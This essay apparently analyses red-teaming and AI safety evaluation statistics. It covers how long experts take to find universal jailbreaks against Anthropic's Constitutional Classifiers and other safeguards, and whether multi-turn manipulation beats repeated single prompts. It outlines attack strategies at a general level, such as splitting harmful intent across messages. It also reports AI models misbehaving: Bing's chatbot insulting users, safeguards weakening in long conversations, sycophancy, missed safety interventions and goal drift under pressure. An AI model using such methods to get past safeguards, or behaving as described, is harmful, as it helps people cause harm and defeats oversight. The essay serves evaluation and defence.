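Other methods begin with real material. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes Dish, an addition to Petri that runs the tested model inside the software it would use in deployment, with the same instructions and tools. In coding tests, this raised the share of audits that Sonnet 4.6 judged more realistic from 9% to 21%, but for GPT-5.5 only from 0.1% to 3%. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor take over a real, harmless coding session and continue it for several turns, so it doesn't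 have to invent the beginning.

Making a test more realistic costs money that could pay for more testing. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared refining each message in a 30-turn audit with spending a similar amount on 235 turns, which the auditor could spread over several versions of the conversation. The worst of these versions showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audits but was much less realistic. Even the most realistic version won only 18% of comparisons on Sonnet 4.6, against 28% for the refined audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend the extra turns for finding as much bad behaviour as possible in current models, which they say rarely appear to game their tests. They favour realism when an evaluator suspects that a model is behaving well only because it has recognised the test.

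## What testers find after hours and weeks of learning one system

A tester who spends days on one model can map which requests it refuses, form a hypothesis about why, and design the next attempt to check that hypothesis. A partial success, such as answers to two questions out of eight, gives them something to build on the next day. Each such step makes later attempts more likely to succeed. FAR.AI's attacks could not improve in this way, because the team had fixed them in advance.

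### Connected hours and separate hours

Suppose the shop's customer-service model sometimes refunds the wrong person, but only in a situation that nobody would create by accident. To create it, a tester has to work out, in order, which details the model uses to find an order, how it treats orders sent in two parcels, and what it does when two customers share an address. Each step takes four hours on average, and the times vary like waiting times for random events.

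The number of things a tester has worked out after *T* hours then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often a random event happens in a given time. Its mean is *m* = *T*/4, and the chance of having worked out all three is

1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2)

| How the shop uses 24 hours | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|
| One tester for 24 hours | 94% |
| Twelve testers for two hours each, without shared notes | 16% |
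| Twelve testers for two hours each, continuing from the previous tester's notes | up to 94% |

If finding the failure took only one lucky discovery, with an average wait of twelve hours, the chance of finding it would be 86% in all three cases. The separate sessions do badly because each newcomer has to make all three discoveries in two hours. Handing over notes solves most of this problem, though notes are never complete and take time to read.

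### Ten minutes for one model, seven hours for another

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by having its experts pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long they took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The first model took ten minutes, because the expert could use a publicly known vulnerability. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

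A two-hour session would have broken the first model but not the second. The tester would have correctly ranked the second as harder to break, but could have said only that an expert needs more than two hours to break it. Four such sessions might have been enough to break it if the same expert had run them all and kept notes.

AISI describes the difference as a factor of about 40, but the two times measure different kinds of work. The seven hours include inventing a new attack, while the ten minutes don't include the time somebody else had spent discovering the vulnerability. Each time also comes from only one test of one model. Davies, speaking about his team's work at AISI in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, called attack time "a pretty rough metric".

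The findings of a short session also depend heavily on its charter. Davies described a model whose safeguards his team broke in about five hours for biological misuse but in about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A tester with two hours would have reported that the safeguards held if the charter covered only biology, but would have broken them almost at once if it covered harmful requests in general. The time needed to break the latest models also varied by company, from about half an hour to five hours.

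AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work a company has put into its defences, and much less to the model's capability. Some of its evidence comes from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents in many situations. AISI then measured how often selected attacks from the competition succeeded against models of varying ability. The models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). Attacks found in a long campaign can therefore serve later as a quick scripted test of other models, at least until developers learn to block them.

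AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. It expected a novice to take far longer than its experts. Davies expected attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improved. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours may therefore become less informative, since a tool that took a long time to develop may need little human time for each new model.

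Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring such statements are depends on who tested the safeguards and for how long.

It also depends on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claim, made soon after Fable 5's launch, that someone had jailbroken the model. Davies said such disagreements can arise when a developer defends very well against a narrow set of requests and people then quickly post harmful replies from the model on other topics.

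### Anthropic's first two tests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have undergone the longest series of tests on one kind of safeguard. These models, which are separate from Claude, monitor users' messages and Claude's replies and block material on topics such as chemical weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests. In the first, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

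The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built an updated version. Of 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts, 4.4% succeeded against it, compared with 86% against Claude without the classifiers. These figures measure how well the classifiers block a mixed collection of attacks, not whether a patient person could find one technique that works on everything.

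In February 2025, Anthropic put the updated version online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

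The different outcomes don't show that the updated version was weaker. If people find a universal jailbreak once in 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 3,000 hours 44% of the time. The public challenge also had fewer questions, all on one topic, and participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would not get such quick feedback. The classifiers also stayed the same all week, while in normal use Anthropic could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

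The success on the sixth day may have come from five days of learning, or from people trying harder after Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. The daily results can't separate the two explanations.

A two-hour session would almost certainly have ended without a universal jailbreak. A two-hour stretch picked at random from the 3,700 hours had about a 1 in 1,850 chance of including the moment the winner succeeded. A newcomer starting at that stretch would still have lacked whatever the winner had learned beforehand.

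### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Anthropic kept changing the classifiers and inviting people to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions. The oldest checked users' messages and Claude's replies separately. The second, called an exchange classifier, judged each reply together with the message that prompted it. The third did the same with less computation, by having a small model screen everything first and pass on only suspicious cases. The fourth based its first screening on calculations Claude had already made while writing its reply.

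Testers again had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on at least six of them and the answers scored at least half as high for detail as those of a model without safeguards.

| Version | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
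| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

*The intervals are calculated from the counts and are not part of the paper.*

The intervals are based on a Poisson distribution, which assumes that discoveries occur at random with a constant chance per query. Under that assumption, 13 observed events are compatible with a true average of 6.9 to 22.2 for the same number of queries, and two events with an average of 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing these by 0.695 million and 0.226 million queries, respectively, gives the ranges in the table, which overlap almost completely.

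Comparing the two rates directly is more useful than checking whether their intervals overlap, because rates can differ even when the intervals do overlap. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the 921,000 queries in the first two tests. If both versions were equally vulnerable, two or fewer of the 15 discoveries would be against the exchange classifier about 25% of the time. So although its observed discovery rate was less than half as high, the data provide little support for the paper's conclusion that exchange classifiers are substantially more robust against universal jailbreaks.

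Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer versions. If those versions were no better than the oldest one, a result at least this good would happen by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence of progress, but the tests differed. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and changed the rewards. The classifiers also guarded different Claude models, a difference that Cunningham and colleagues don't expect to matter much for the first comparison.

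Testers also learn as they work, which violates the assumption behind the table's intervals. A tester who works towards a jailbreak for 27 hours sends many queries that have almost no chance of succeeding, and then one good idea may lead to several vulnerabilities. If discoveries cluster like this, the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate.

A two-hour session could not have told these versions apart. Testers of the final version sent about 114 queries an hour, or 228 in two hours. At the rates in the table, that many queries would have about a 0.4% chance of revealing a serious vulnerability in the oldest version and a 0.1% chance in the final one. The actual chances were probably lower, because the successful testers had usually prepared for much longer than two hours.

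#### No universal jailbreak in the bounty programme

In these tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as fully universal only if it worked on all eight questions. Testers found four such jailbreaks for the oldest version, one for the exchange classifier and none for the last two versions. The paper also gives the usual standard, which requires a jailbreak to work on most questions in a domain. The single serious vulnerability in the final version arguably meets that standard, since it worked on at least six questions.

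In the bounty programme, nobody found a jailbreak for all eight questions in 569,000 queries to the two-stage version. By the rule of three, such jailbreaks should turn up at most about five times per million queries. Yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. That limit applied only to the programme's participants and their methods, and it was no guide to what a better-equipped team could do.

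Some attacks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that used techniques effective against the oldest version. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker may therefore need more time after a first success to find a version that produces useful answers. A tester who stops at the first harmful-looking reply can't tell how much the attack has reduced the model's ability.

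Long testing also revealed that bugs in the software around the classifiers sometimes let attacks through. Even a perfect classifier can't help if the system doesn't apply it correctly, so Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the complete system and doing regular human red teaming alongside automated tests.

### How far to trust the hours

The four universal jailbreaks for the oldest version took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100. The 100 hours is a single case, so this large difference could be due to chance. If discovery times vary like waiting times for random events, one new time would exceed the average of four earlier ones by at least this ratio about 7% of the time, even with no real difference between the versions. In every version, the serious vulnerability that was quickest to find took 30 hours or less, so the exchange classifier's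 other one must have taken no more than 30 hours.

Testers reported these times themselves, so they may have misremembered them or differed on whether to count reading, thinking or attempts on other models. Some may also have overstated their time out of pride in a difficult attack, or understated it to look skilled. Anthropic instead estimated total hours from system logs divided into five-minute blocks. Those logs don't record planning done away from the system, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

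The average time to a discovery also leaves out everyone who failed. The tester who found the serious vulnerability in the final version reported 30 hours of work, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours, roughly 58 times as much. A company that hires one person for 30 hours shouldn't expect to find the same vulnerability.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots a discovery curve, which shows the share of harmful requests for which testers have found a working attack after trying one strategy, two strategies and so on. Requests that never succeed still count in the total, so the curve may level off below 100%. The area under the curve summarizes how early the successes came.

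For example, suppose half of the requests succeed against each of two models within ten strategies, all on the first strategy for one model and all on the tenth for the other. Both models have a final success rate of 50%, but adding up the cumulative success rate after each strategy gives 5 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The same method would work with hours instead of strategies if testers recorded when they gave up. Timm and colleagues, who measured searches in dollars, treated the amount spent on a failed search as a lower bound on the cost of success.

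#### Who takes part

Each test had a different rule for which participants counted. The 183 counted in the prototype test had each made at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. Of the 13,960 people who tried the public challenge, the 339 counted had each answered at least one question successfully. Including everyone who tried it raises the total from about 3,700 hours to more than 10,000. In the 2026 comparison, Anthropic counted only queries from users whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time.

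Selecting participants by whether they had some success makes the group look more skilled and makes each discovery seem to take less time, though there are good reasons to leave out people who were merely curious. The estimated hours needed to break a system therefore depend on whose hours are counted.

Prizes influence who takes part and what they look for. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people or teams who completed the public challenge, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours participants spent on it. Most participants earned nothing. Highly skilled professionals may have better-paid work, which could help explain why outside experts found jailbreaks that participants in the later bounty programme missed.

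For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. This gives testers a reason to keep developing a promising attack instead of submitting it early. It should help a programme find the most dangerous failures, but longer discovery times may then reflect the new rewards as well as stronger safeguards.

### Learning to get the best out of a model

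Evaluators who want to know what a model can do face a similar problem. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*.

AISI spent two weeks improving an agent that performs cybersecurity tasks. The team kept the same underlying model but revised the agent's instructions, its tools and the way it handled longer tasks. The success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved agent could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the unoptimised version needed.

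It isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to new tasks. AISI says in its main text that the gain was on its development tasks, which it used while improving the agent, but the chart's caption describes those tasks as a separate set. If AISI measured the gain on the development tasks, some of it may come from adjustments that help only on those tasks.

A two-hour session would at best have produced the earlier score, and its results would not have shown that two weeks of work could raise it. A tester who finds no way past a safeguard knows that a better attack may exist, but a capability test always produces a score, which looks like a complete answer.

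More computing power can also raise such a score, because it lets an agent work for longer or make more attempts. In 2026, AISI reported that giving agents more computing power changed their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Good agent design may replace some of this computing power, since the well-designed agent achieved the same result with 13% of the tokens.

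The value of elicitation also changes between generations of models. In late 2024, the best software built around a model raised success rates on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, by almost 40% compared with a minimal set-up. By 2025 the gap seemed to be closing. AISI couldn't tell whether newer models needed less help, whether the problems had become too easy to show a difference, or whether developers of the surrounding software hadn't caught up.

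The ten-point gain comes from one model in 2025, and newer models may benefit more or less. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, solved the institute's hardest simulated network attack. AISI acknowledged in 2025 that it doesn't always build a special agent for each model and may therefore underestimate what models can do. A low score on a dangerous ability after brief preparation is much weaker evidence than a high score.

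## Manipulation over several turns, compared with more single attempts

After a refusal, continuing the conversation often seems to work better than starting a new one with a different message. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier results in which people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time, while automated single messages had single-digit success rates against strong defences. But those results compare people with automated attacks, as well as several turns with one. A five-turn conversation also gives the tester five chances to succeed, which could raise the success rate even if earlier messages had no effect on later replies.

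Test planning depends on why manipulation over several turns finds more failures. If the reason is that it gives more chances to cause a failure, a computer can find the same failures by sending many single prompts. But single prompts won't find failures that occur only when the earlier exchanges are in the model's context, no matter how many are sent.

### Why a conversation might succeed

An attacker can spread a harmful aim over several messages that each look harmless. The model's own replies stay in its input, so by the time the request becomes explicit, the model may already have accepted a misleading premise or written part of the material. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *MT-JailBench* that many safeguards work best when a single message states the harmful intent openly. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that a filter scoring one message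 at a time can't detect an intention split across several.

The tester also learns from each reply and can use that knowledge in a new conversation. After a refusal, for example, the tester could start over with a better opening message. A fair comparison therefore has to separate the effect of the conversation history on the model from the effect of what the tester has learned.

### Cisco's test of 15 models

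The largest recent comparison comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies. They sent 30,090 single prompts (2,006 per model) and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
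| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok were almost equally vulnerable to single prompts, but in the multi-turn test Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of the 15 models and Grok had the highest. Anyone choosing between them on single-turn results alone would have missed this difference. Switching on reasoning lowered Grok's multi-turn rate to 43.47%.

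The comparison doesn't show that the extra turns caused these differences. Conley and Chang paired the results by model, not by prompt, and they call their analysis "comparative rather than causal". If the conversations had simply continued from the same single prompts, the extra turns should not have halved the success rate on Nova, so the two tests probably differed in requests and techniques as well as in length.

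The multi-turn figures are also less precise than they would be with 6,986 independent attacks, because the attacks took place in only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation are not independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, treating every attack as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If all attacks in a conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the margin would be about 6 points. A 6-point margin is too wide to rank the eight models with multi-turn rates between 8% and 16%, but too small to account for Gemini's rise of 55 points.

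Newer models have replaced those in the table, so the figures don't show how current products perform. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a company might add.

### Five turns are also five tries

If each message has a 10% chance of success, regardless of what came before it, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Counting any success in five turns would therefore give a rate about four times as high as a single-message test, even without any manipulation across turns.

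By the same arithmetic, Cisco's single-turn rates would rise to its multi-turn rates after about five independent tries for Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok, about seven for Gemini 3 Pro and about ten for GPT-5.4. These counts are small enough that extra tries might explain much of the increase, but they are probably too low because some requests are much harder than others.

The design of *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) makes this problem easy to see. The study put 989 requests about financial misconduct to nine openly available models. When a model didn't give harmful help at the first attempt, an attacking model continued the conversation, using feedback from automatic judges, until it succeeded or reached the fifth round. The table compares the results for two models with those expected from independent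 tries at the first-round success rate.

| Round | Nemotron-3-Nano: observed | Independent tries | Qwen3-30B-A3B: observed | Independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 78.2% | 65.0% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 89.8% | 72.2% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 95.2% | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 95.9% | 97.8% | 80.1% | 98.9% |

Dimino and colleagues conclude that longer testing exposes vulnerabilities that emerge only through interaction. But Nemotron's results are almost exactly what five unrelated attempts would produce if every request were equally difficult. The attack success rate for Qwen rose much more slowly, presumably because many of the remaining requests were unlikely to succeed on any attempt.

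The conversation may still have had an effect. If Nemotron also had some very difficult requests, unrelated attempts would have done worse than the formula, and the conversation may have made up the difference. To find out, the researchers would have needed to try the failed requests four more times in new conversations, rewording them each time because the models ran on a setting that usually gives the same reply to the same message.

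A scoring rule that counts a success at any turn also makes each turn another attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, report one success rate based only on the final reply and another that counts a success at any of the first ten turns. They warn that an attack that stops as soon as a judge accepts a reply can exploit the judge's mistakes.

### How much depends on the search budget

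Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of extra tries by running five published multi-turn attack methods on the same 159 harmful requests. They first gave each method the settings its inventors had used, with up to 50 messages per request. Then they limited every method to ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success under these limits only if three automatic judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

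| Method | Original settings | Limited budget | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| B | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| C | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| D | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| E | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Under the original settings, method A looked more than three times as effective as method E. With equal limits and stricter judging, E did better. Method B's success rate fell only slightly under the lower limit, but most of its apparent successes disappeared when three judges had to agree. A reported multi-turn success rate may therefore depend more on the number of messages and the choice of judge than on the conversation itself.

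Another of their experiments shows the value of extra tries. Repeating one general strategy, with some randomness in how the attacking model worded its messages, eventually worked about as well as using a different strategy for each run.

However, the two methods that did best under strict conditions, C and E, both write each message after reading the target model's previous replies. The other three plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that making better use of the replies may explain the difference. They compared multi-turn methods only with one another, so their results don't show whether the model also needed to remember the conversation.

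*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the tester's memory matters by itself. With equal query limits, most of the automated attacker's advantage came from remembering failed exchanges that the target model could no longer see.

### Comparisons with one attempt each

Another approach allows one single-turn attempt and one multi-turn attempt per request. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 10,389 attacks, each two to six turns long, and compared some of them with single-turn attacks on the same harmful requests. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single-turn attacks did worst, six-turn attacks raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

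The messages were written in advance, so the attacker's ability to react to replies can't explain the difference. But the comparison favours multi-turn attacks in three ways:

- A different program wrote the single-turn attacks, and it may simply have been worse at the job.
- Song and colleagues had selected multi-turn attacks for the collection because they worked on several test models. The single-turn attacks did not go through the same selection.
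- The 44.8-point figure comes from categories chosen for their low single-turn rates. Some of those rates were probably low by chance, which makes the gap look larger.

One attempt each is also not an equal number of messages, since a six-turn attempt uses six.

The results also depend heavily on the judge. Against one small DeepSeek model, the multi-turn attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time according to one automatic judge and 26.6% according to another. When people checked a sample, they found that the first judge had flagged 60% of the harmless replies as harmful. The second agreed with the human labels only 13.4% of the time.

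In a more closely controlled comparison, allowing extra turns raised the success rate only slightly. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained to make another AI agent misuse its tools. Its success rate on the hardest tasks peaked at 73.1% with a single message and at 77.4% with up to three turns. The single-turn attacker was allowed longer messages but ended up writing ones about as short as the multi-turn attacker's. Three turns leave little room for gradual manipulation, so the result may not apply to longer conversations.

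### The payment study

A study of AI agents that make payments shows how one technique can produce almost all of an apparent multi-turn effect. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) used attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make a simulated bank's AI agent send money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attacks on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, once with only the attacker's last message and once with all of the attacker's messages in order.

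The table covers the tests in which the agent was allowed to pay some recipients but not others. Success meant that the agent paid a forbidden recipient in the simulation, which could be determined from the payment records without a judge.

| Type of attack | Last message only | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| One category | 1 of 2,184 (0.05%) | 112 of 2,183 (5.1%) |
| The other eight categories together | 9 of 37,140 (0.02%) | 18 of 35,335 (0.05%) |

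Across all categories, replaying the whole conversation succeeded about 14 times as often as sending only the last message. Excluding the first category, it succeeded only about twice as often, and both rates were very low. Nearly all the successes in the first category came from one technique, which contest participants had used in 103 attempts during eight sessions. The technique worked on seven of the 14 models.

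With this technique, the earlier messages more likely supplied something the last one needed than simply gave the attacker extra tries. The technique succeeded in 111 of 1,441 multi-turn tests (7.7%) but in only one of 532 single-turn tests. If each message had succeeded at the single-turn rate, an attacker would have needed about 40 messages to reach 7.7%. There were fewer single-turn tests, which suggests that in many attempts the last message didn't contain the technique at all. In those cases, replaying that message alone removed the attack itself as well as its context.

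These figures come from replaying recorded attacks, with no changes to the messages in response to the new model's replies. A tester who adapted the messages might have succeeded more often, particularly in the categories where replaying the conversation made almost no difference. The successes also came from few people. One contest session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments in the table's tests, so these thousands of tests provide much less independent evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

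Uchibeke's company makes a product that checks payments before they go through, so he has an interest in showing that models fail without it. The tests in the table ran without that product, and he has released the data for others to check.

### How much of the conversation a successful attack needs

Removing earlier messages from a successful conversation tests more directly whether the attack depended on them. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) deleted messages from the beginning of attacks of up to five turns and sent the rest in a new conversation. The attacker's remaining messages stayed the same, while the model wrote new replies.

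On average, about half of the messages were enough to reach the same result. For two-turn attacks, the averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of cases for one attack method and 64% for the other. For one of the methods, Wei and colleagues also examined 111 successful five-turn attacks, which needed an average of 2.6 messages.

This suggests that many multi-turn attacks can succeed without the whole conversation, though many still need some of it. The method may underestimate how much they need, because Wei and colleagues tried several shortened versions of each attack and took the shortest one that worked. Each version was another try, so a short one could have succeeded by luck.

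An attacker may also have needed a whole conversation to discover a message that works by itself. Wei and colleagues emphasise that their test measures what an attacker needs to repeat a success, not to find one. An evaluator could use the shortened attacks as a quick regression test after a model update, but would still have needed the longer conversations to find them.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

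None of these studies fully separates extra tries, the tester's learning and the model's memory of the conversation. An experiment could do so by giving every method five messages per request and varying who remembers the earlier exchanges:

| | The model sees earlier exchanges | Each message starts a new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester reads earlier replies** | An ordinary conversation | Five single messages, each improved after the last reply |
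| **The tester doesn't read them** | A conversation that follows a script | Five unrelated single messages |

Suppose a single message succeeds on 10% of requests, five unrelated messages on 35%, five separate messages that the tester improves along the way on 45%, and an ordinary conversation on 60%. Extra tries would then add 25 percentage points, the tester's learning 10, and the model's access to the conversation history 15. If the improved messages and the conversation had equal success rates, there would be no sign that letting the model see the history helped overall.

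*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gives multi-turn attacks five turns and one single-turn method up to five queries. The single-turn method uses the target model's replies to improve its next message, but the target never sees the earlier attempts. A full comparison of multi-turn manipulation with repeated single attempts would also need attempts that don't build on earlier ones, and equally capable testers throughout.

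Testers should know whether they are limited to single messages or can use several turns, because someone limited to single messages would write each one to stand alone. Deleting the history from a multi-turn attack would make single messages seem less effective than they are, since a message such as "make the second part more detailed" is useless in a new conversation.

Researchers comparing a long conversation with separate attempts also have to decide whether to match the number of messages, tokens or working hours. A model normally processes the whole conversation again at every turn. If each message and its reply take up 500 tokens, five separate exchanges require 2,500 tokens of processing, while a five-turn conversation requires 7,500. A 40-turn conversation requires about 20 times as much processing as 40 separate exchanges. Storing earlier calculations can reduce this processing,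 but a comparison with equal numbers of messages should still report tokens and working hours.

The same judge should grade every condition without knowing which is which. It should see all five replies together, because a model may give harmful information in pieces that look harmless separately. If success at any turn counts in a conversation, success in any of the five separate attempts should count too.

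Researchers would need nearly 400 requests per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 50% and 60%. Zhang and colleagues used 159, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more. Using the same requests in every condition would probably reduce the number needed.

Finally, the researchers should report results for each technique and cluster their uncertainty estimates by the person or session that produced the attacks. In the payment study, averaging over all techniques would have made conversation seem to help attackers in general, although most of the effect came from eight sessions.

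### Which of these failures short sessions miss

Most of the attacks in these studies took no more than ten turns, and many took five or fewer. At a minute a turn, a ninety-minute session has room for 18 five-turn conversations, so conversation length doesn't prevent a short session from finding such failures.

A short session often includes too few attempts to reveal a failure. If an attack works in 5% of five-turn conversations, 18 conversations give a 60% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A 95% chance requires 59 conversations, or about five hours. For failures that a single message can also produce, an automated test is a more efficient way to make that many attempts.

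That calculation assumes the tester already knows the right technique. In the payment contest, participants used the successful technique in only eight of the 790 sessions with forbidden recipients. Most newcomers would not think of it in ninety minutes, and sending more messages of the usual kind would not help them. They would need either a campaign in which testers build on one another's discoveries or a record of attacks that have worked elsewhere.

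A tester with a broad charter may also drop a conversation after the first refusal and never reach the third turn. An evaluator can prevent this by reserving some sessions for conversations of five to ten turns on a single topic.

Failures with an onset of dozens of turns, such as safeguards that weaken in ordinary long chats, are out of reach of five-turn attacks.

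## Slow change in long conversations and long agent tasks

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft let some users try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days they were posting conversations in which it insulted them or declared its love for them. Microsoft explained that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or slip into an unintended tone. On 17 February it limited sessions to five turns. Microsoft said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so a tester who sampled typical conversations would rarely have seen one that long. The limit ended every session before the trouble usually began, but also cut off long conversations that were going well.

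In August 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages over a long time, it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations about self-harm. The company had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often safeguards fail in ordinary use.

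### What changes as a conversation grows

Some failures appear even in short conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks such as writing code and revealed the instructions one piece per turn, as people often do. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message removed most of the loss, so their wording wasn't the main cause. Models tended to guess early what the user wanted and then stick to the guess.

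The loss appeared even in two-turn conversations, so a tester can find it in a short session by spreading the task over more than one message. Most prepared tests state the whole task in the first message.

Growing agreement with the user is more likely to need a long history. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and gave models this material before testing them. The largest increases in excessive agreement came from user profiles like those some chatbots store between conversations, with a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A profile is much shorter than the conversations behind it, so its effect depends on its information about the user, not the amount of text. A tester could find much of the same problem by adding a profile to a short conversation.

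Delusional beliefs are the most worrying case. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted twelve-turn conversations in which a user's delusion develops. In about 40% of the 128 runs, the model never offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help. Because every conversation was the same length, the result doesn't show whether longer ones would be worse.

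Behaviour doesn't necessarily keep getting worse. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' replies moved away from those of a reference model that kept to the original goal. The gap levelled off, and simple reminders reduced it. All these studies used models that developers have since replaced, and the gap may level off at a different size in newer models.

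### A simulated fund manager

An agent's actions are easier to score than the tone of a conversation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and measured whether they kept to their assigned goal. The initial instructions told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing three months, the agent received new share prices and used tools to buy and sell. The researchers had sorted the shares into two groups, one for each goal, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was serving.

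In one version of the experiment, the agent came under pressure for 30 steps. It read emails from unhappy investors and news of competitors doing better with the opposite strategy, and colleagues distracted it with unrelated technical questions. If it gave in, it read articles praising the change. None of these messages told it to change its goal.

The drift score compares how much of its budget a model puts into stocks that fit its goal with and without pressure. The score is the fraction without pressure minus the fraction under pressure, or zero if the second is larger. If the model invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Subtracting this way keeps a model that is simply bad at the job from counting as one that drifts. Each score is an average over 20 runs.

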